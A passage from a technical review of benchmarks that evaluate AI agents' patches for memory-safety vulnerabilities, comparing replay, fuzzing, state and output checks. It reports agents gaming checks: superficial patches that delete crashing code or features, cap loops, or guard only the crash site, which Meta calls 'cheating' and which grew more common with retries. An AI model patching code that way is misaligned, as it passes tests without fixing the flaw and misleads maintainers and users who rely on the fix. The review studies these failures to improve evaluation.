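Meta kept 136 of them, fewer than 3%. The crash had to occur every time and produce a usable stack trace. The fix had to stop the crash by changing source code outside the harness. Finally, Meta fuzzed the fixed program and dropped the bug if any new crash appeared.

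That last filter makes crashes easier to interpret because the fuzzer had already failed to find an unrelated bug in the developers' fixed version. A crash in a model's version is therefore probably due to a flaw in the model's patch. The filter also makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic, since maintainers can't choose to patch only programs with no other bugs that the fuzzer can find.

The filter also favours programs that are hard to fuzz, because a slow or shallow harness rarely finds a crash. Meta's criteria don't require the fuzzer to rediscover the original bug in the unpatched program. For some of the 136 bugs, the fuzzing stage alone might therefore pass an empty patch, although replay would reject it.

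A smaller set, AutoPatchBench-Lite, contains the 113 bugs whose cause lies in a single function. Meta used it to test a simple patch generator with several language models. The generator collects the functions named in the stack trace and prompts a model to rewrite one of them. It then compiles the program and replays the original exploit input. If either step fails, the generator sends the model the error message and prompts it to try again. After five failures, the generator starts a new conversation so that the model does not keep repeating a bad approach.

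A patch that built and passed replay counted as generated. Meta then fuzzed the patched program for ten minutes, using the harness that had first exposed the bug. The generator got no feedback from this stage or the next, so the model could not adjust its patches to pass them.

### Comparing the program's state

Patches that survived fuzzing then went through what Meta calls white-box differential testing. A script runs the model's version and the developers' version on inputs from fuzzing and compares the values in memory. Unlike fuzzing, this can catch a patch that never crashes but gives wrong results.

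The script first chooses where to compare the two programs. The model and the developers may have edited different functions, and the programs naturally differ inside those functions. The script therefore collects the call stacks that lead to each patched function and finds their lowest common ancestor, the deepest function the stacks share. It then moves up one more level and uses the debugger LLDB to read the arguments, local variables and return values there.

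Suppose the record library has these functions:

```
parse_file
  read_record
    read_header     <- the model adds a length check here
    copy_payload    <- the developers add theirs here
```

Both call stacks pass through `read_record`, so that is the lowest common ancestor. The script compares the programs one level up, in `parse_file`, after `read_record` returns. If both versions reject a record with n = 200 and return the same error code, the states match, even though the checks are in different places.

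The patch that rejects every record passes re-fuzzing but would fail this comparison, because for n = 10 it returns an error and the developers' version returns the payload.

The comparison can also reject a safe patch. Suppose the developers' patch rejects any record with n above 60, while the model's patch copies the first 60 bytes and continues. Neither version overflows, but `parse_file` receives an error from one and a shortened payload from the other. Whether the shortened payload is acceptable depends on what the library is for. Shen and colleagues object more generally that two programs can behave identically without passing through the same intermediate states, so they compare the program's final output instead.

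Some developers' fixes don't deserve to be called "a trusted implementation", as Help Net Security's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) describes them. Shen and colleagues, who also built their benchmark from ARVO, audited the developers' fixes and found that some missed the root cause and many included unrelated changes. A correct patch that leaves out those changes could fail Meta's comparison.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix is not always wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, on ordinary coding tasks, a tool called PatchDiff flagged 260 of 877 plausible patches for such differences. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, because it is often unclear what a program should do with an unusual input. Meta's experts, by contrast, gave a firm verdict on all 44 patches.

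Some values change for reasons unrelated to the patch, so Meta's script runs each input three times and ignores any field that varies. It also skips every field whose name contains "build" or "time", because build identifiers had caused false alarms. This crude rule would skip a field called `timeout`, for example, so a patch that set the wrong timeout could still match. If both versions exceed the script's time limit, Meta counts their behaviour as the same, although neither run has produced a state to compare.

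For some bugs, the script could not make a comparison on the original exploit input, because the developers' version never reached the point where the debugger would have stopped it. Meta does not say how many bugs this affected or what verdict the script returned for them.

### From 73 patches to five

Meta published the most detail for its own model, Llama 4 Maverick, which generated patches for 73 of the 113 bugs. Of these patches, 44 passed fuzzing. Security experts compared those 44 with the developers' fixes and rejected 39, which both replay and fuzzing had wrongly accepted. The state comparison passed 12 of the 44, including all five that the experts accepted.

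| Checks passed | Patches | Correct, according to the experts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and replay | 73 | at least 5 | at least 6.8% |
| Also ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 5 | 11.4% |
| Also state comparison | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |

(Meta's wording leaves open whether the experts reviewed every patch that passed fuzzing. They probably did, since 12 patches are 10.6% of the 113 bugs, which fits the top of the range that Meta reports for the full sequence of checks.)

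The experts did not review the 29 patches that fuzzing rejected, so 6.8% is only a minimum for the share of patches that were correct before fuzzing. If all 29 were wrong, fuzzing removed 43% of the 68 wrong patches and raised the share correct to 11.4%. If four of the 29 were correct, the share was already 12.3% before fuzzing, and fuzzing slightly lowered it.

Four wrongful rejections seem unlikely, since the developers' versions had all passed fuzzing. But some of the 29 may have failed because of trouble with the tool rather than a crash. Meta's *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark*, the guide to the released code, lists a separate count for patches that fail the fuzzing stage with "decode errors".

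Some of the 39 false accepts may have removed the original vulnerability but broken something else. The experts judged whether each patch was correct, and Meta does not report how many of the rejected patches left the vulnerability in place.

The state comparison rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches, so for most of them there was probably already an input that made the patched program behave differently from the developers' version, but no oracle that could recognise the difference. Opad had more often lacked suitable inputs, though part of this contrast may come from the method, since comparing internal values exposes more differences than comparing outputs.

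Fuzzing longer can help if a test lacks inputs, but not if it lacks an oracle. If all 29 rejected patches were wrong, 57% of the wrong patches survived ten minutes. Under the steady-rate model, that is consistent with each wrong patch crashing about once every 18 minutes, in which case an hour of fuzzing would leave only two or three of the 68. It is equally consistent with the 39 survivors never crashing, in which case an hour would leave all 39. A single measurement at ten minutes can't distinguish between these explanations, but the state comparison makes the second more likely for many of the patches.

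Meta reports that the state comparison agreed with the experts on 84.1% of the 44 patches. A test that rejected every patch would have agreed on 88.6%, because only five were correct. The more useful result is that the comparison removed 82% of the wrong patches and kept all five correct ones. But with so few correct patches, a comparison that wrongly rejected a third of them on average would still keep all five about 13% of the time, so this result doesn't answer Shen and colleagues' objection.

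For a new vulnerability, a tester would have no developers' fix to compare against. They would have 44 patches that had passed every available check, and about one in nine of those would be correct.

### A weak patch generator and early-2025 models

That ratio depends heavily on the quality of the patches tested. Meta's generator prompted the model to assume that the cause of the crash was in one of the functions on the stack trace. Often the cause was in an earlier function, not on the trace, that had corrupted the program's data. In those cases the model could not write a correct patch, and its patches could pass replay only by hiding the crash.

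With a stronger patch generator, a larger share of the patches that survive the same ten minutes of fuzzing would be correct. Suppose half of 100 patches are correct, and fuzzing again removes 43% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. About 29 wrong patches survive alongside 50 correct ones, so 63% of the survivors are correct. The share is higher only because the generator produced fewer wrong patches, since fuzzing removes the same fraction of them as before.

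Across the models Meta tested, about 60% of bugs got a patch that passed replay, and 5–11% got one that passed every check. The confidence intervals overlapped, so Meta drew no conclusion about which model was best. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated patches for 61.1% of the bugs (about 69), but only 5.3% (about 6) had one that passed every check.

Even the lower figures overstate the rate of correct repair. Llama 4 Maverick had 12 patches that passed every check, or 10.6% of the bugs, but the experts accepted only 5, or 4.4%. These results come from a simple generator using models from early 2025. By 2026, the best agents were solving more than half of the tasks in Shen and colleagues' stricter benchmark.

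### Retries and superficial fixes

Llama 4 Maverick produced 44 of its 73 patches on the first attempt and the other 29 on later attempts. (Coincidentally, 44 patches also passed fuzzing, but they were not the same 44.) The number of patches that passed replay was still rising at the tenth attempt. Meta concluded that more computing power raises the success rate and that more retries could help.

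This conclusion applies only to replay. Meta also observed that superficial fixes, which it calls "cheating", became more common when the model had to retry within the same conversation. These patches stopped the crash by changing or removing code but left the underlying problem in place.

A likely reason is that the feedback after each failure shows only that the program did not build or still crashes, and deleting the crashing code is an easy way to pass both checks. Allowing more retries could therefore raise the number of patches that pass replay without raising the number that are correct. Meta could have tested this by sorting the experts' verdicts by number of attempts, but it published no such breakdown. The same concern applies to Meta's suggestion of using the benchmark's tools as a reward in training.

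Meta proposes letting the model answer "I cannot fix it", though this would lower the success rate somewhat. That answer would be right for a bug whose cause is outside the functions the model may edit. Meta also says that its later checks, particularly the state comparison, caught most of the superficial fixes.

### Seeds, sanitizers and cores

How much testing a fuzzer does in ten minutes depends on its set-up. Neither Meta's announcement nor its guide to the released code states which inputs the fuzzer started from, which sanitizers it used or how many processor cores each run had.

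The starting inputs probably matter most. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), fuzzing from the original exploit input protects better against similar inputs, although a patch can still pass while the flaw remains reachable by another route. Shen and colleagues describe AutoPatchBench's fuzzing as a single undirected run, in which the fuzzer tries to reach as much new code as possible rather than concentrate on the known vulnerability. They argue that such a run rarely finds further crashing inputs for that bug. The fuzzer could spend most of its ten minutes far from the patched code.

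The choice of sanitizer could also change the result. ARVO is meant to reproduce the crashes that OSS-Fuzz found, so each program is presumably built with the sanitizer that reported its original crash. If that was AddressSanitizer, a patch that replaced an overflow with a read of uninitialized memory could pass.

The number of processor cores affects how many inputs the fuzzer can try in ten minutes. Fuzzing 73 patches for ten minutes on one core each takes about 12 hours of processor time, and a machine with 80 cores, the minimum Meta suggests for best performance, could run them all at once. With eight cores per patch, a ten-minute run could do as much fuzzing as one core does in up to 80 minutes, so two teams could both report "ten minutes" after testing their patches by very different amounts.

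The released benchmark is also slightly larger than the one Meta announced. Its full set has 142 bugs instead of 136, and the Lite set has 120 instead of 113, so new scores are not exactly comparable with the published ones. Running the full set requires about 3 terabytes of storage, and Meta advises allowing a day for the first run, mostly to build more than 200 container images and test the patches. Later runs take a few hours.

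## PatchBench: related crashing inputs and eleven patching agents

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, has 213 C and C++ tasks from 32 projects. AutoPatchBench relies on undirected fuzzing alone, but Shen and colleagues also search near the original exploit input. They replay dozens of related crashing inputs on each patch and compare the patched program's output with that of a correctly fixed version.

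### Bugs fixed far from the crash

Before building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues ran agents on *SEC-bench*, an earlier benchmark of 300 tasks, and checked each patch by replaying a single exploit input. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. But 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack, the stack trace in the sanitizer's report. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash-stack functions, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks edited a crash-stack function and passed replay.

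How far the crash is from its cause depends on the type of bug. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent systems on SEC-bench. All of them did well on heap buffer overflows, where the crash usually occurs at the place that needs fixing. They differed most on use-after-free and null-pointer bugs, where the program may have freed the object or failed to set the pointer long before the crash.

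Shen and colleagues also suspected that agents were reproducing fixes from their training data. They scored each patch for similarity to the developers' fix, basing 60% of the score on the edited code and 40% on the control flow and data flow around it. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of patches from three agents scored above that threshold, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and could not run anything.

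That is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem. Many overflows have one obvious fix, and an agent that can read the whole project and test its work should find that fix more often, even without having seen it before. Still, a benchmark can't distinguish skill from recall if the published fix solves the task.

From ARVO's bugs, Shen and colleagues kept only those whose fix lies outside the crash stack. They also required the route to the fix to differ enough from the route to the crash. If P is the set of functions on the stack when the exploit input first reaches the code that needs fixing, and C is the set on the crash stack, the overlap is

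ρ = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

and a task qualifies if ρ is at most 1/2. Suppose the record library crashes in `copy_payload` but the developers fixed the bug in `read_header`. If both stacks also contain `parse_file` and `read_record` and nothing else, they share two of four functions. That makes ρ exactly 0.5, so the bug just qualifies.

To make memorised fixes less useful, Shen and colleagues moved each bug into newer code. They reversed the developers' fix to get an edit that reintroduces the bug. They then searched for the newest version of the project in which this edit applied, the program compiled, the exploit input caused the same error and the developers' fix stopped it. Finally, they renamed variables, restructured loops and swapped blocks in the surrounding code so that the developers' fix would no longer apply as written.

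Finally, they wrote a reference fix for each task by hand, starting from the developers' version. They discarded tasks where that version didn't fix the cause. For example, ARVO's recorded fix for a heap overflow in the graphics library Skia only changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input, so the exploit input stopped working but the overflow remained.

On the finished benchmark, between 0% and 1.4% of the patches from three agents counted as memorised. About 40% scored zero because they edited entirely different places from the reference fix. The drop may therefore partly reflect harder tasks, since a patch to the wrong function can't resemble the reference fix.

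Other evidence suggests that these bugs are unusually hard. The patching system described in *Prism* (2026) fixed 13 of the 21 AIxCC bugs whose fix was not on the stack trace (62%), compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%). PatchBench's solve rates therefore probably understate how well agents repair an ordinary sample of bugs.

### Twenty minutes of fuzzing on the unpatched program

Shen and colleagues fuzz each unpatched program in two ten-minute stages. The first uses ConcFuzz, short for concentrated fuzzing. Shen, Kolluri and colleagues designed it in *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (2020) to find the best place for a patch, using only a program and one exploit input. They needed many runs that resembled the exploit, some that triggered the bug and some that did not, to see which branches in the code correlated with the failure.

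ConcFuzz first runs the exploit input and records the sequence of branches it takes. It then changes bytes of the input and notes which branches are affected. To explore the hundredth branch, it keeps the bytes known to influence the first 99 fixed and mutates others. The new input usually follows the exploit's path up to that point and may then diverge. In the record library, the copying loop depends on the length field but not on a tag byte, so ConcFuzz would try many lengths, only some of which cause an overflow.

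The method can miss a byte's influence. Suppose the code accepts an input if either of two bytes has the right value. If both are right in the exploit input, changing one at a time has no effect, so neither seems to matter. ConcFuzz therefore also changes bytes in pairs, but trying every larger combination would take far too long. The 2020 version also never makes the file longer or shorter, although it can change a length field inside the file.

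The second stage uses whichever ordinary fuzzer OSS-Fuzz lists for the harness. Some fuzzers stop as soon as a starting input crashes, so starting from the exploit input alone works badly. Shen and colleagues first mutate the exploit input on the developers' patched version to get up to ten starting inputs. They then fuzz the unpatched program and let the fuzzer continue after crashes.

ConcFuzz found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, and the ordinary fuzzer a median of 4. As a rough illustration, if each variant were a random crashing change to the lowest length byte, the record-library patch that rejects only lengths above 128 would pass all four variants 18% of the time and all 33 less than once in a million. Real variants come from a search around one path and are less independent, so ConcFuzz's actual advantage is smaller.

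### Sorting the inputs with a reference fix

Shen and colleagues run each input on both the unpatched program and the program with the reference fix, so they can exclude crashes caused by other bugs.

| Unpatched program | With the reference fix | Use |
|---|---|---|
| target crash | no sanitizer error | crashing set |
| no sanitizer error | no sanitizer error | benign set |
| any other combination | | neither set |

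The crashing set always includes the original exploit input. An agent's patch then has to pass four checks.

| Check | Requirement | Bad record-library patch that it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Variant replay | no sanitizer error on the crashing set | reject only n above 128 |
| Sanitizer check | no sanitizer error on the benign set | correct limit, but write a zero byte after the payload |
| Output comparison | same output as the reference version on the benign set | reject every record |
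| Unit tests | pass every test that the reference version passes | reject every record, if a test uses a valid one |

The sanitizer check partly fills the gap in Atlantis's approach, because the benign set can include n = 60, the only length at which the patch that writes an extra zero byte overflows the buffer. The lowest length byte has 61 harmless values, including 60, so a hundred independent benign inputs would include it about 81% of the time. The patch that tests n + 4 would probably pass all four checks, because nothing steers either fuzzing stage toward the four huge lengths that still overflow.

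For the output comparison, Shen and colleagues modify the harness to record what the program produces, such as decoded values or the contents of files it writes. They run the reference version three times and discard inputs whose output varies.

The comparison needs inputs that produce a meaningful output. RDKit, a chemistry library, rejects almost any random file, so the reference version and a patch that disables the parser would return the same error. Shen and colleagues therefore wrap each fuzzed input in the minimum structure that RDKit's parser accepts. But they require only one benign input with a comparable output per task, so the comparison could be quite weak for some.

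### Results for eleven agents

Each agent received the repository, the sanitizer report, the exploit input, and commands to build the program and replay that input. Each could spend up to $5 per task, except Atlantis, whose four workers could each spend up to $5. The table shows the share of the 213 tasks that each agent passed. "Behaviour checks" combines the three checks other than variant replay.

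| Agent and model | Replay | Variant replay | Behaviour checks | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models above | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
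| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

(OpenHands is an open-source framework for coding agents, and Claude Code is Anthropic's agent.)

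On average, the agents passed replay on 83.1% of tasks and all checks on 45.3%, which gives the 1.83-fold inflation. Variant replay, where the average pass rate was 65.9%, accounts for a little under half of the drop. Of Codex's 207 patches that passed replay, 174 also passed variant replay on the related crashing inputs, and 126 of those passed the behaviour checks too. Testing with more crashing inputs alone would therefore have missed many of the wrong patches.

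Replay also ranks the agents badly. OpenHands with GPT-5 comes fourth on replay but eighth on the full set of checks, while OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash comes eighth on replay and sixth on the full set. The top four agents on replay score within two percentage points of one another, but their scores on the full set range from 42.3% to 59.2%. Only five tasks separate the top three agents on the full set, so their order means little.

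The agents could replay the exploit input as often as their budgets allowed, so it isn't surprising that the best ones nearly always passed that test, but they had no access to the variants. Replay results can also be misleading when agents do not see the exploit input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave three Claude models 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust without the exploit inputs. They checked the patches by replay and with the tests that developers had added along with their own fixes. From Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Claude Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose from 77.7% to 90.2% on replay and from 43.8% to 60.7% on the developers' tests. About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that passed replay failed the developers' tests.

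For the newest model, the replay score is therefore about 1.5 times the stricter score, so PatchBench's large gap isn't due only to its choice of hard bugs. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a developer's test can require a particular design as well as a safe program.

### Older systems and newer models

The three AIxCC systems did worse than Codex, even with newer models than they used in the competition. Shen and colleagues attribute this largely to the systems' frameworks. Some of Atlantis's agents follow fixed workflows designed for weaker models, and one can edit only a single function. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's search component failed to find relevant code, so Buttercup produced no patch. RoboDuck ends a run if a patch fails to apply and it has no other patch, or if the model isn't confident enough to continue. The benchmark also supplied only one exploit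 input per task, whereas Atlantis and Buttercup were designed to receive more crashes as they worked.

Shen and colleagues cite Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), which tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the AIxCC final and found that the model mattered more than the framework. PatchBench's results only partly support this. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the solve rate ranges from 29.6% in RoboDuck to 59.2% in Codex. In OpenHands, it ranges from 31.5% to 58.2% across six models. A poor framework can therefore lower the solve rate about as much as a weak model can. Even among general-purpose agents, Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate was nine percentage points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

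When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25, Codex's solve rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The agents also tended to fail on the same tasks. At the $5 limit, all eleven failed on 67 tasks, and the other ten together solved only 20 that Codex did not. Running several agents and always picking the best patch would therefore solve at most 146 tasks, or 69%.

PatchBench's results do not cover the newest models. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which scores finding and patching bugs together, GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% in November 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.3%. The combined score could hide a larger improvement in patching alone, but it is no reason to expect the newer model to solve most of the remaining tasks.

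### A local guard in mruby and RDKit

The most common failure was a check or resize close to the crash that left other ways to trigger the bug. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that passed replay but failed a later check. This happened with the mruby bug described earlier, CVE-2022-1276, from SEC-bench. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) rates its severity at 8.4 out of 10 and warns that an attacker might be able to run arbitrary code.

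Mruby compiles a script to bytecode, then runs it on a virtual machine. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler places each one in its own register. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and places that in one register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine whether to read separate values or an array.

Assigning to part of a string is also a method call, and the assigned value counts as an extra argument. A keyword argument takes up one more place. With 12 positional arguments the total is 14, and neither the compiler nor the virtual machine uses an array. With 13 the total is 15, and the virtual machine reads the arguments as an array. But the compiler compares the number of positional arguments with 14 when it should use 13, so it doesn't pack them into one, and the virtual machine reads out of bounds.

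The developers corrected that comparison. The agent added a type check in the virtual machine but left the comparison wrong, so assignments to array slices still crash. Also, if the first argument of a string assignment is an array, the check passes and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it were the full list of arguments, so the script silently gets the wrong result.

Variant replay can expose the remaining crash only if one of the variants assigns to an array slice. If the exploit script assigns to a slice of the string `"1"`, changing the two quotation marks to square brackets would turn the string into the array `[1]`. ConcFuzz changes bytes in pairs, but even after choosing the right two bytes, it would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of randomly giving them the right values. Only a comparison of outputs or a suitable unit test could expose the silent failure.

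A task from RDKit shows the same weakness. Malformed values overflow a vector (a resizable array in C++), and Codex's patch enlarges that vector just before the point of overflow. Other crashing inputs carry the same values into different arrays, which the patch does not enlarge. These related inputs are useful because they reach code that the original exploit input does not.

### Deleted features and changed output

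Related crashing inputs can't expose a bad patch if it deletes the code they exercise. In a task from the network library nDPI, Buttercup stopped an overflow by removing the whole block that extracts metadata from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Like the record-library patch that rejects every record, this patch stops the crashes by disabling a feature.

Other patches keep the feature but change its results. Assimp, a library for 3D models, had a loop that sometimes skipped a face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the returned model. When the project's unit tests didn't cover the changed results, only the output comparison rejected this kind of patch.

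On average, patches passed the sanitizer check on benign inputs in 95.7% of tasks, compared with 79.9% for the unit tests and 75.5% for the output comparison. New memory errors were much rarer than changes in behaviour, at least on these inputs. The 95.7% probably overstates how safe the patches were, because the fuzzers found the benign inputs by running the old code, so nothing the agents added could guide the search.

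When Shen and colleagues removed the output comparison and kept the other checks, the average solve rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. The increase ranged from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. They reviewed the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and judged all of them wrong.

That is encouraging, since a comparison with a reference fix can also reject good patches. But with no mistakes in only 18 patches, the true share of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level. The review also did not cover patches that had failed other checks.

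Some wrong patches passed every check. Reviewing by hand, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the accepted Codex patches (about nine of 126) and 6.8% of the accepted Atlantis patches (about seven of 103) left the root cause partly unfixed. These patches had changed the program in ways that none of the test inputs exercised. Excluding them lowers Codex's solve rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

### When the reference fix is missing or incomplete

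A new vulnerability has no reference fix, so Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead. This would catch the missing metadata in nDPI, but it could also reject a correct patch. In mruby, the correct fix changes the results of some scripts that had run without crashing but given wrong answers.

If a reference fix is incomplete and a related input still crashes the fixed program, the sorting step leaves that input out of the crashing set. An agent's patch with the same gap then passes. Checking the reference fixes by hand reduces this risk, but many published fixes have gaps.

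In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) wrote extra exploits for 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. For 40 of them, at least one exploit still worked after the official fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for crashing inputs in a set of 203 vulnerabilities and found 32 vulnerabilities that can also be triggered in the patched code. Some of those may be separate bugs near the original one, so they may not all mean that the fix failed.

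PatchBench's other main limit is that all its inputs come from fuzzing the unpatched program. Iranmanesh and colleagues instead used a system in which one agent writes an exploit, a second patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacker found a new working exploit in 41 of 101 runs after the patch had blocked the first. The share ranged from 31% to 47% across four models. These figures are upper limits on how often the attacker found a truly different exploit, because the system checked that each exploit worked but not that it took a new route.

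Many of those exploits would probably work on the unpatched program too, so fuzzing that program could in principle have found them. Attacking the patch makes them easier to find because the attacker can read what the new code checks. In the record library, an attacker who sees the patch compare n + 4 with 64 could work out that a length near 2³² makes the sum wrap around. The old code contains no such check to guide a fuzzer.

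The attacks also led to better patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues passed each new exploit back to the patching agent, then tested the final patch on exploits that neither agent had seen. With the attack rounds, patches blocked an average of 84.7% of the unseen exploits that the official fix stops, up from 80.9%, and 62.5% of those it misses, up from 47.1%. The full process cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single patch attempt.

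## Patches that stop the crash and are still wrong

Attacking a patched program, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did, exposes a bad patch only if the program can still be exploited. Three studies from 2026 instead examined large numbers of AI-written patches and sorted the wrong ones by type of mistake. None of them re-fuzzed the patches, so any estimate of what more fuzzing would have found is an inference from what sanitizers can detect. In the study with the most detailed breakdown, more fuzzing would probably have found roughly a quarter to a half of the mistakes.

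### 145 wrong patches from ten agents

In early 2026, Team Atlanta tested ten agent and model combinations on 63 AIxCC crashes and found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Each agent received the code, the crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, a script built the program, ran the project's tests, replayed the crashing input and returned any error to the agent. The team then reviewed all 630 results by hand and cross-checked 456 of them.

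Those 145 patches came from only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. An average of about four of the ten agents went wrong on each of those 34, so the agents tended to get the same bugs wrong.

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had run Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 63 vulnerabilities. It fixed 33 of them, and for another 20 its patches passed the automatic checks but failed human review, so 38% of its apparent fixes were wrong. In Team Atlanta's test, the best combinations fixed about 45 vulnerabilities, and about 20% of their apparent fixes were wrong. The weakest fixed about 36, and about 40% of their apparent fixes were wrong. The improvement may be larger than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues combined the results of three runs, whereas Team Atlanta ran each combination once.

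The table gives Team Atlanta's categories. The counts add up to 155 because some patches had more than one fault. The last column is an inference, since the team did not test it.

| What was wrong | Count | Could a sanitizer report the remaining fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour altered or broken | 55 | rarely |
| Symptom fixed, cause left in place | 38 | sometimes, if another route leads to the cause |
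| Guard too weak or missing | 28 | usually |
| Wrong function or type | 15 | usually, if it affects memory use |
| Wrong mitigation strategy | 15 | only with a check written for that kind of attack |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | unclear |

In the largest group, the patch removes the vulnerability but the program no longer works correctly. Several agents added a correct null check but also an early return that skipped the rest of the function's work. Zhang and colleagues found similar mistakes in 2025. One patch to the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion uses neighbouring pixels and the patch mishandled them. A patch to the Java library Commons Compress rewrote relative symbolic links as absolute paths when it should only have checked where they led. A sanitizer would not report either mistake. For the early returns, MemorySanitizer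 could help if the skipped code would have set a variable, and a leak checker could help if it would have freed memory.

Patches that fix only the symptom are harder to classify. Some agents reset a dangling pointer where the program crashed but didn't change the shared function that should have set it. As with the systemd double free, a fuzzer could expose such a patch only if its harness reached another caller of that function.

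Agents also enlarged buffers instead of correcting the calculation that overflowed them. If a patch to the record library raised the buffer from 64 to 256 bytes, n = 200 would fit, but any n above 256 would still overflow, and a fuzzer would find one almost at once. But if the original mistake is that a loop always writes one element too many, a single spare element stops every overflow. One patch in Team Atlanta's sample doubled an allocation, and the program then read uninitialized data from the extra space, a mistake that only MemorySanitizer could catch.

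For bugs that cause timeouts, Zhang and colleagues saw agents add a fixed limit on the number of loop iterations without fixing the cause of the endless loop. After such a patch, the fuzzer finds no more timeouts. But the program produces incomplete output for a legitimate file that needs more iterations than the limit allows, and the fuzzer does not detect this.

Re-fuzzing works best on patches with weak guards because the original error can still happen. For example, some agents compared a requested allocation with the number of bytes remaining in the input buffer, but the threshold still allowed huge allocations. An allocation above the fuzzer's memory limit would expose the flaw.

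The main example of a patch that calls the wrong function comes from Wireshark. Many agents sized a buffer operation using `tvb_reported_length`, which returns a packet's declared length, a number an attacker controls. AddressSanitizer would report the resulting bad access if the fuzzer produced a packet whose false length triggered it.

A patch that uses the wrong mitigation can leave an attack open without causing any memory error. In a variant of the Log4Shell bug, the Java logging library Log4j looks up an address an attacker has placed in a log message. Many agents restricted the lookup to certain protocols, but the correct fix is to disable it. To detect this, a fuzzer would need a hook like Jazzer's for Log4Shell, and the hook would fire only if a permitted protocol still led to a dangerous lookup.

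Weak guards and wrong functions account for 43 of the 155 entries, or 28%. Adding every patch that fixed only a symptom raises the share to 52%. More fuzzing therefore had a reasonable chance of exposing about a quarter to a half of the mistakes. It would expose fewer where the harness did not reach the fault or the build lacked the right sanitizer.

Team Atlanta instead showed a model several patches that had passed the automatic checks and prompted it to choose the one most likely to be correct. On vulnerabilities with at least one wrong patch, this selection matched or beat the best single agent for every pool size from three to ten, and three candidates gave the best results on average. Like Fix2Fit, the method uses differences between candidate patches, but the model reads the code instead of running it. Selection can't help when all the candidates share a mistake, and the clustering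 of errors in 34 vulnerabilities suggests that this happens fairly often.

### The tests that developers wrote with their fix

Developers who fix a bug often add a test for it, and that test usually checks that the program behaves correctly as well as that it doesn't crash. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench, from 209 vulnerabilities with such tests in 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair systems on each vulnerability, five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that passed replay and the project's existing tests, but 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed the tests that developers had added with their own fixes.

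The bug in PHP's range function, mentioned earlier, shows why replay and fuzzing accept some of these patches. The function lists the values between two endpoints, which may be numbers or characters. It gives each endpoint a type code: 4 for an integer, 5 for a decimal and 6 for an ordinary string. A string that holds a single digit, such as `'0'`, gets 7. If either code is at least 6, the function runs this check:

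```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * 6)
    /* mixed types: treat both as numbers */
else
    /* treat both as strings */
```

The sum is meant to show whether both endpoints are strings. For `range(1, '0')` it is 4 + 7 = 11, so the function correctly treats both endpoints as numbers. For `range(9.9, '0')` it is 5 + 7 = 12, so the function treats the decimal 9.9 as a string, reads its bits as a memory address and crashes.

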